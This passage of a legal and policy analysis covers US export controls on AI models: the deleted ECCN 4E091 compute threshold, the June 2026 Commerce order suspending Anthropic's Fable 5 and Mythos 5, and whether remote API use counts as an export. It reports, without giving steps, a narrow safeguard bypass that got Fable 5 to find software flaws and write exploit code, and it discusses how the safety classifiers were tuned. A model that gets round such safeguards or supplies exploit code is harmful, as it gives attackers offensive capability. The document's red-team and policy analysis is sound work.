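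The threshold would also have missed some specialized models. BIS's examples of dangerous models included one trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help a non-expert produce a weapon. Such a model might be small. With 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, it would take 6 × 10^22 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the threshold, so 4E091 would not have covered it.

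A count of training operations also leaves out the computing power used to run the finished model, which made a large difference in AISI's cyber tests. A military with plenty of chips could get better results from weights that BIS had classified as harmless.

Most of these problems matter less if officials use the threshold only to decide which models to examine first. The largest general-purpose models are probably the ones most worth testing for military uplift, and counting operations is an easy way to find them. The problem with 4E091 is that BIS used the count to decide who needed a license, without any criterion for what the model could do.

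### Objections from industry and allies

The rule's opponents objected mainly to its chip controls and to the way BIS had sorted countries into three groups. Few were worried about model weights. Companies in the favored countries could buy chips fairly freely, while arms-embargoed countries could get almost none, as before. The remaining countries faced a limit. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) indicates that this limit was about 50,000 of the best chips then available, or up to 100,000 for governments that made certain commitments.

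Nvidia and AMD argued that these limits could push countries to buy Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had led 120 countries to doubt whether they could rely on American AI. The European Commission objected that BIS had given dozens of countries second-class status. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the favored list, so a company in Poland or Portugal faced restrictions that a company in Spain did not.

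Harithas thought the damage would be gradual. Countries in the middle group might cooperate on their own less advanced AI, good enough for most purposes, and slowly stop depending on the United States.

Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that the rule did have supporters, including some AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment thought that parts of the rule were less dramatic than they looked, and that its demands on model weights were lighter than leaked drafts had suggested. BIS had also tried to limit the burden on ordinary buyers. Each year, a company in the middle group of countries could buy chips equal to roughly 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s, by the rule's measure of performance, without the purchases counting toward its country's limit. Companies that wanted many more could apply to become validated end users.

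These replies answer the complaint about ordinary commercial use better than the complaint about trust. A government planning its national infrastructure has reason to worry about a limit that Washington can change, even if the limit is generous today.

The control on weights had a much smaller commercial cost, because foreign customers could still use closed models through an API. A Polish company might resent being barred from holding an American model's weights when a Spanish company was allowed to, but developers rarely offered the weights to either. The objections that led to the rule's withdrawal are therefore weak evidence about whether a control on weights alone could survive.

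### From the announcement to the deletion

In January 2025, law firms had reason to expect much of the rule to last. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to start preparing, because the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump administration officials.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would rescind and replace the rule. (The Government Accountability Office dates the press release May 12.) The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and planned to formalize the rescission later in the Federal Register.

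The government had not yet rescinded the rule when many headlines, including Wiley Rein's and ABC News's, said it had. The text of 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months.

| Date | What happened | Status of 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The rule takes effect | In the regulations; compliance not yet required |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces that it will rescind the rule | In the regulations; BIS will not enforce it |
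| May 15, 2025 | The main compliance date passes | Unchanged |
| January 15, 2026 | The compliance date for the security standards passes | Unchanged |
| November 19, 2026 | A new BIS rule takes effect | Deleted |

BIS seems to have come close to removing the control on weights earlier. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that in February 2026 BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, and withdrew it about two weeks later. The government's published plan for that rule was to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issue a simpler replacement, which left open whether the control on weights would survive.

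Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the GAO whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can then vote to reject them. In its 2026 decision, the GAO accepted Commerce's explanation that it had only begun to rescind the January 2025 rule, so there was no final action to review yet. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO concluded that the Act did cover the instruction not to enforce the rule, and confirmed that BIS had never submitted that instruction to Congress.

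The GAO's opinion did not make BIS start enforcing the control, but it showed how uncertain the position was for developers. A company that exported covered weights without a license was violating a regulation that had not been repealed, and was relying on a press release for protection. BIS could have begun enforcing the regulation without writing a new rule.

ECCN 4E091 was therefore still on the control list in June 2026, when the Commerce Department acted against two of Anthropic's models. The department wrote to the company instead of enforcing the entry. Enforcement would have affected every developer with a closed model above the threshold, and it would not have restricted access through an API.

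BIS finally removed the Diffusion Rule through an interim final rule on a different subject, Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. BIS's November 15 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), doesn't mention model weights or the Diffusion Rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS described the new rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The firm saw this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

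The rule took effect when BIS published it on November 19, and Holland & Knight reported that 4E091 came off the control list the same day. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the rule as formalizing the rescission that BIS had announced in May 2025. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's statement that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

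Neither A&O Shearman nor the National Law Review lists a replacement control on weights among the rule's main provisions. The new license requirements cover chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. BIS thus tightened control of the hardware used to train and run models while dropping its only list-based control on the most advanced closed weights. A developer that wants to send such weights abroad now has to check the end-use controls, the lists of restricted recipients, and any letters BIS has sent it.

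## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This is the only publicly known case of the US government using export law against a model already in use because of a report about what the model could do. Anthropic shut off both models that day. Commerce partly lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 on June 26 and withdrew it for both models on June 30. Fable 5 came back online on July 1.

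### The launch, the report and the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity.

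Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who could fully defeat Fable 5's safeguards would therefore get much the same abilities from an ordinary subscription. Before the launch, outside testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours looking for ways to do this. The outside testers included the US government and the UK's AISI, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of the testers found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behavior.

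Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies the company with computing power. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that other companies also warned the government.

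Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and called the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic did not address the alleged refusal in that statement or in its later account.

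The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. Its main requirement was that Anthropic, until further notice, apply for a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg story). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited his legal powers but gave no reason for using them.

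Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, though Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans in the United States. It did so because the requirement took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed online.

### What the finding established

The Amazon report was a finding about safeguards. A finding of military uplift would also have needed to identify a foreign military or intelligence service, a task it wanted to perform, and the tools it already had. No public account of the report includes any of these. Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", which suggests officials thought the danger was obvious.

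Anthropic mostly disputed the baseline, meaning what other models could already do. It repeated the work in the Amazon report with other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in the same Chinese series as Kimi K3. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. On these results, a foreign intelligence service would have gained nothing from the outputs in the report.

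This answers the report well, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the bypass was. The researchers' examples show the least that someone could get from Fable 5 with this method. A more determined user might have got more, and testing weaker models on the same examples would not reveal it. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product. Its June 12 statement also mentioned only minor, previously known flaws. On June 30, it published an account reporting that Fable 5 had written exploit code.

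The design of the safeguards explains part of the disagreement. Anthropic set Fable 5's safety classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. According to Anthropic, the reported method only reached requests within this margin. But an outside tester who sees the model answer a request it is supposed to refuse will consider the safeguard broken, and can't easily tell whether the same method would also work on more dangerous requests.

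It isn't clear who in the government checked the finding before June 12. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives questioned Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked which agencies, contractors or outside evaluators had taken part, what the factual basis was for a risk of military-intelligence use, and whether other models had the same capability. A finding of uplift should address roughly these questions.

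Most of the publicly known checks came after the order. Over the following two weeks, Anthropic, Amazon and government officials reviewed the evidence together. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, also tested Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, it counts against the view that the original safeguards had largely failed, although CAISI's own conclusions would be better evidence than Anthropic's description.

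The report also does not explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. That model already had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic relied mainly on choosing trustworthy users. A way around Fable 5's safeguards would not help anyone else get access to Mythos 5. Semafor reports a separate concern that would explain the restriction better. US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

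### From military intelligence to every foreign person

The letter rested on EAR section 744.22(b) and ECRA section 4817(b)(1). The first deals with military-intelligence users in named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to a Canadian programmer as much as to a Russian intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

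A defender of the letter could start with the word "diversion". BIS can act on the risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in a named country even if it goes somewhere else first, as with the seeker model's weights in Singapore.

BIS could extend this reasoning to every country for a model that people use over the internet. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Canada, or pay someone in Brazil to pass on questions and answers. If any foreign user might be doing this, every foreign account carries some risk of diversion.

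This argument would apply equally to Americans. A US citizen in Ohio can pass answers to the officer as easily as someone in Toronto can, but the letter did not require a license to serve the citizen. If a small chance of diversion is enough to bring the whole world under the provision, its list of countries no longer limits anything. The table shows how far the letter went beyond the users that section 744.22 is about.

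| User of Fable 5 | Military-intelligence user in a named country? | License required by the letter? | Access on June 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service | Yes | Yes | None |
| A Canadian programmer in Toronto | No | Yes | None |
| An Indian citizen on a work visa at Anthropic in California | No | Yes | None |
| A permanent resident of the United States in Ohio | No | No | None |
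| A US citizen in Ohio | No | No | None |

In a Mondaq article, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence. But it objects to using that risk to justify a license requirement for everyone.

Section 4817 has no list of countries, so Commerce may have relied on it for the worldwide scope and on section 744.22 for the power to impose the requirement by letter. But an interim control under section 4817 requires the government to have identified the technology as emerging or foundational. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the required process for identifying it and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. No published account of the letter mentions such an identification.

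Both provisions also assume that giving someone access to a hosted model is an export, which lawyers dispute.

Even if the letter was lawful, export law was a poor fit for the reported danger. Anyone could have used the bypass, and a license requirement for foreigners would not have stopped an American criminal. The order addressed that risk only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. A company that checked passports could have complied and still left the bypass open to American users.

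### How the controls came off

Anthropic held online meetings with officials after the shutdown, and its technical staff met them at the Commerce Department on June 15. The government eased the controls in two further letters.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Reasons and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License required for every destination and foreign person | Same | No reasons given |
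| June 26 | No license for listed organizations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees | No change | "Appropriate safeguards" for trusted partners; Commerce can change the list at any time |
| June 30 | No license required | No license required | Three undertakings by Anthropic |

The June 26 letter listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He also reserved the right to revise the license requirements if circumstances changed.

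Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, because it could approve Mythos 5's users one organization at a time. It could not do that for Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for the general public, so its release depended on the safeguards.

The exemption for Anthropic's own foreign employees came two weeks after the order. Until then, some of the people best able to fix the problem legally needed a license to work with the models. Rozenshtein had warned about this on June 15.

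As a fix, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior described in the Amazon report, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a Fable 5 user's request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also increases the number of harmless requests blocked during ordinary programming.

In the June 30 letter, as quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick recorded three undertakings:

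- Anthropic would proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models.
- It would work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would inform the government of any malicious activity.

None of these sets a capability level or a test that a model must pass. The second also goes well beyond the Amazon report, because it covers models that Anthropic had not yet built. Anthropic published more detailed commitments the same day. It promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for government testing.

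Export licenses often carry conditions, but in this settlement Commerce withdrew the license requirement after Anthropic made promises. No public account mentions a license being granted. The State, Defense and Energy departments usually review license applications, so these letters may have avoided that review. It's also unclear how Commerce would enforce the promises, though the most obvious way would be to send another letter.

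The government kept some influence over Mythos 5 after lifting the license requirement. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with officials to give more Glasswing partners access, at home and abroad. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Four weeks earlier, the President's order on AI testing had described a voluntary process. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

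### A fast response or an arbitrary one

The main argument in the government's favor is that it acted quickly. Commerce acted three days after the launch, restored Mythos 5 to selected organizations in two weeks, and lifted all the controls in 18 days. Writing a new entry on the control list would probably have taken longer than the whole episode. Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, cited the two weeks as proof of the department's diligence.

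There is also a case for acting before the evidence is complete. Officials had a credible report that the safeguards on a very capable model had failed in some way, and they could not know immediately how badly. If the bypass had been much broader, two weeks of open access could have allowed a lot of damage. A short suspension while experts investigate is a reasonable response to that uncertainty. The government would have a stronger case if it had given Anthropic written evidence at the start and a date for reviewing the order.

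The case against the government is that nobody outside it could tell what standard it was applying. Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass led to a recall, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models, because no company knows how to prevent every bypass. But its June 12 statement supported letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called on the Commerce Department to publish guidance on the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models might have the same weakness.

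Many cybersecurity specialists also thought the order did more harm than good. More than 80 of them, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Companies and agencies had been using the models to find flaws in their own software. While the models were offline, defenders lost that help, but attackers could still use other tools.

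The order also came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In contract negotiations, the company had asked the Pentagon not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The judge called the government's record justifying these actions "slim".

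Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic won a permanent block on one important designation because the court found constitutional and procedural faults in it. However, an appeals court let a second designation stand, so the Defense Department can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. The appeals judges were divided, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

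The evidence that the export order was a punishment is circumstantial. Besides this history, Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. But the order came from a different department than Hegseth's, after a warning from one of Anthropic's own investors, and Commerce lifted it fairly quickly. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI also held back a new model at the government's request.

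A published standard would have made the suspicion much easier to test. If Commerce had said in advance what kind of bypass would lead to a restriction, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each met the description. Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score bypasses. One of its four criteria is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. This is close to a measure of uplift, but it doesn't specify who the user is, and an intelligence service starts from a very different baseline than a teenager. The other three criteria cover how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it.

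### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigation lawyers, filed its case in federal court in Washington, DC, on June 23 (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). It had built its product with the help of Fable 5, and its programmers included Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a small company could never regain the ground it lost while the model was offline.

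Legion asked the court to set the order aside and forbid its enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA and other statutes. The Harvard Law Review notes that the complaint also treated Fable 5 as protected informational material.

The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July 31 notice from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

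The encryption cases also ended with the government relaxing its controls before a final ruling, though that took years rather than the week it took here after Legion sued. A company that receives such a letter may have good reasons to settle, since it would be without its product during litigation and will need the government's goodwill for its next model. Anthropic responded to Legion's suit by saying it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the situation quickly. If future orders are as short, customers may also struggle to get a ruling before their cases become moot.

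### What Commerce did about later models

No one had publicly reported a similar letter to another AI developer by late November 2026. This is weak evidence that BIS has sent none, because these letters are private. The public learned of Anthropic's letter because the company announced it within hours and Bloomberg obtained a copy. A developer that received one before releasing a model could comply without any customer noticing.

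For the later models that are publicly known, the government seems to have relied on requests. OpenAI showed it GPT-5.6 before launch. On June 26, the company released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step toward a repeatable process for future releases.

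Anthropic's next model in the series, Mythos 5.1, also went only to a group of US organizations. In September the company said, in nearly the same words as in June, that it was coordinating with the government to extend access. The White House's cyber office had meanwhile asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico story reported in Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

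These requests had no published legal basis, and the companies could in theory refuse them. But after June, any developer considering a refusal knew that Commerce could impose a worldwide license requirement on a Friday evening. The letter may therefore have affected later models more than it affected Fable 5, which returned within three weeks with a slightly stricter classifier.

Commerce has still not published a standard for deciding when a model's capabilities justify a restriction, though its November rule on remote access set one for hardware. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts that rule's limit for a data center serving a company from a restricted country at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' computing power. A supplier can check its customer's plans against that number before shipping, but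 a developer about to release a model has only the June letters and the promises Anthropic made to have the restrictions lifted.

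## Whether remote use of a model is an export

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export of the model, even though users never received its weights. If that reading of the law is right, BIS can require a license before any foreign military uses a closed American model. Otherwise, BIS can still keep the weights in the country, but a Chinese missile laboratory may need only an account to get the model's help with its seeker.

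A control on the weights alone would deny the laboratory a private copy but leave much of the uplift in place, because the four engineers in the seeker example could have done all their work without holding the weights.

### The weights, the running model and the answers

BIS could try to control the weights, the running model or the individual answers. What it can do about each depends on three definitions in the EAR:

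- **Technology** (section 772.1) is information necessary to develop, produce, use, install or repair an item. As quoted in the Defense Technology Security Administration's *Technology Definitions*, it can take any form, including blueprints, formulae and speech.
- **Release** (section 734.15) happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes such material to a foreign person in speech or writing.
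- **Export** (section 734.13) is an "actual shipment or transmission" of an item out of the United States, or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it.

The weights are the easiest case, because sending the file to Singapore is an export whether it counts as software or as technology. The classification matters inside the United States, because giving a foreign person object code is not a deemed export. BIS treated weights as technology in a 2025 control list entry that it has since deleted. A developer could now argue that weights are more like object code, since computers run them and people cannot read them. According to the Harvard Law Review, letting a foreign employee work directly with the weights probably does release technology.

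When someone uses a model remotely, they send a prompt and get an answer, and the model's weights stay on the server. This is an export of the model only if using the model transmits or releases it.

A model's answers leave the country whenever someone abroad reads them, so the dispute is about whether they are technology. Under BIS's rules, information that doesn't meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. A poem is therefore not covered, but detailed instructions for making a part on the control list may be.

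| What BIS controls | Who would need a license | Effect on the missile laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who sends the file abroad, and perhaps a developer whose foreign staff handle it | It cannot lawfully get a copy, but can still use the API |
| The running model | The developer, for every foreign user the requirement covers | It loses access if the developer recognizes it |
| The answers | The developer, for each answer that contains controlled technology | It loses help with listed items, but keeps general engineering help |

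### BIS's opinions on cloud computing

The best evidence against treating remote access as an export is three letters that BIS wrote years before anyone sold access to a language model.

In January 2009, BIS answered a question about companies that rent out computing capacity over the internet. Customers stored data or ran programs on a company's machines, and the company could not see what they were running. BIS concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR because the company was not sending its customers any commodity, software or technology. The company therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationalities.

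BIS warned that a company would still need a license under section 744.6 if it knew that its service would directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

BIS can therefore restrict some remote use of a model without deciding whether access is an export. Section 744.6 also lets BIS tell a company by letter that a particular activity needs a license. Such a letter could have barred Anthropic from serving foreign military-intelligence agencies, but it would have been a poor basis for ending a Toronto programmer's access.

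BIS issued the next opinion, listed in its *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", in January 2011. It concerned a cloud company's foreign network administrators, who might see customers' controlled data. BIS reasoned that the company was not the exporter of its customers' data, so it made no deemed export to its own staff. Burns (2011) pointed out that the internet raises the same problem, because foreign administrators of the servers that relay the data could also read it. The opinion is less helpful to an AI developer, which supplies its own model rather than just storing someone else's property.

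BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is much closer to the case of a hosted model. A company wanted to let customers use applications on its servers without downloading them, and BIS found that this involved no export of software. The company also asked about foreign government users of certain restricted encryption programs. BIS replied that they needed no license to use the software on a server in the United States. It was therefore willing to let a foreign government use a program remotely even where sending that government a copy would have required a license.

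Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objects that a remote user can use the program exactly as if it were on their own hard drive. This is true of a hosted model if the user is a missile laboratory that only wants answers. But the server's owner can monitor the user and cut off access, which isn't possible with a copy abroad.

A court might give these opinions little weight. Under BIS's regulations, advisory opinions are not determinations of whether an item is subject to the EAR, and BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to a different result. An AI developer's situation differs from the one in that letter, since the developer supplies the program and can usually read the prompts. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was the only major export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing, so a developer could not assume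 that the State Department would take the same view of a seeker design under the ITAR.

### Whether using a model releases it

BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) updated the rules for software and technology stored or sent through the cloud. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*, the new definition of release requires that controlled information actually be revealed to the foreign person, so a brief look at an item or theoretical access to its technology is not necessarily enough.

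Someone who uses Fable 5 doesn't see its weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as a release of the model. For users abroad, the government could instead turn to the other half of the definition of export, which covers transmission out of the United States. But that half requires an "actual" transmission, and the model file stays in an American data center.

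The government may have a better argument under a provision on software keys that BIS added in December 2024. Under that provision, a key that lets someone use software needs the same authorization as the software. An API key is a password that lets a customer's programs use a hosted model, so BIS could argue that sending one to China needs the same authorization as sending the model there.

But the provision seems to be about keys for software that the customer has or will receive, since it discusses exporting the two together. It also covers only software and hardware, so it would not apply to weights if BIS kept treating them as technology. And applying it to login credentials would be hard to reconcile with the 2014 opinion, because customers of an online storefront presumably needed some way to log in.

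Commerce could also cite the Treasury Department's Russia sanctions, which already cover certain cloud-based services. According to Harvard Law Review, this reading probably does not extend to export controls, because the sanctions rest on a different statute.

### Whether the answers are controlled technology

The government's position has some support among practitioners. Loveless calls it persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export law has always covered intangible technology and that the cautious course is to stop a deemed export first and settle the technical facts later. Loveless assumes that access is a deemed export, which is the point in dispute.

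Rozenshtein offers a way around that problem. A model's answer might itself be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use something controlled under the EAR, and the developer plainly transmits the answer. The 2014 opinion allows for this reading, since BIS wrote that there "may be export of technology" when a remote user gets processed data back.

It is also fairly clear that the AI developer would be the exporter. In the 2009 opinion, BIS said that a company renting out computers does not export the results of its customers' programs. An AI developer, however, produces the answer with its own model and uses filters to control whether it is sent. The developer therefore fits the EAR's definition of an exporter as the person in the United States who can "determine and control" what leaves the country.

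It is hard to decide which of a model's answers to control. The EAR generally control only the technology that is "required" for a listed item, meaning the part responsible for the performance that put the item on the list. Suppose an engineer at the missile laboratory asks a model how to manufacture an infrared detector good enough to be on the Commerce Control List, and the model gives a working process that nobody has published. That answer is probably controlled technology. Suppose the engineer then asks how to write a program that follows a bright spot across a video. The answer might help just as much with a missile seeker, but it also has civilian uses, such as filming birds, and many textbooks contain it. The laboratory could make considerable progress with questions of this second kind.

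The entries on intrusion software don't cover the software itself, so they may well not apply to working attack code from a model, even though they could apply to an explanation of how to write it. The exploit code in the Amazon report might therefore not have been controlled.

A developer would have to make these distinctions within seconds, for every answer and each destination. It could train a classifier to help, but the classifier would often be wrong about the thousands of technical limits in the control list. It would also struggle to recognize controlled technology that a user requested in harmless-looking pieces.

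Even if some answers are exports, it doesn't follow that BIS can require a license for all use of a model. Harvard Law Review notes that the June letter named the two models but not particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone make. Users have at most potential access to answers the model has not written yet, and the 2016 rule suggests that potential access is not a release. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that the developer's safeguards don't reliably block the controlled answers. A test of those safeguards would be relevant evidence, so this is one of the few places in export law where a technical finding could bear directly on the legal argument.

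### Distillation

A foreign laboratory can also use a model's answers to build its own model. In this process, called distillation, the laboratory sends the model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign companies such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' capabilities in this way. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a press report that fear of distillation by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the June order. The press report had a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

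If enough of a model's answers can be used to train a copy, the government could argue that giving access to the model amounts to releasing it. But distillation does not reveal the original weights. It produces a second model with different weights, which imitates the first mainly on the kinds of questions the laboratory asked. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, which a skilled programmer can laboriously turn back into something like source code. The EAR still don't treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export, so the possibility of reconstruction is evidently not enough by itself.

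The comparison is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. Unlike that code, though, a hosted model does not cross the border.

Distillation also depends on how much output a laboratory can collect. Suppose it needs a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens. A customer who asks 20 questions a day and gets 500 tokens per answer would need about 274 years to collect that much. The threat of distillation is therefore a reason to restrict bulk use, but only a weak reason to require a license for an ordinary foreign customer. A limit on each account would not be enough, because a laboratory with 10,000 accounts, each used at that customer's rate, could collect its billion tokens in ten days.

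### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clear authority over remote use. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and extend the statute's penalties to it. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

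The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senator McCormick. WilmerHale reported on November 18 that the bill had not become law. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

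The members who spoke for the bill mostly had chips in mind. In the debate reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Baumgartner gave the example of a Chinese firm that rents a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center. But the bill covers any item under ECRA, which probably includes a weights file on an American server. A foreign user who sends prompts to that server could therefore be accessing the file remotely. Baumgartner also told the House that the definition applied to people from countries such as China and Russia, but the bill covers every foreign person, including Canadians.

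A finding of military uplift would be an obvious way for officials to meet the bill's "serious risk" test. CAISI's seeker result would easily meet it, but so would much weaker evidence. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive capability at all. The bill would permit either approach, and he expects agencies to drift toward the second because it is much easier to administer.

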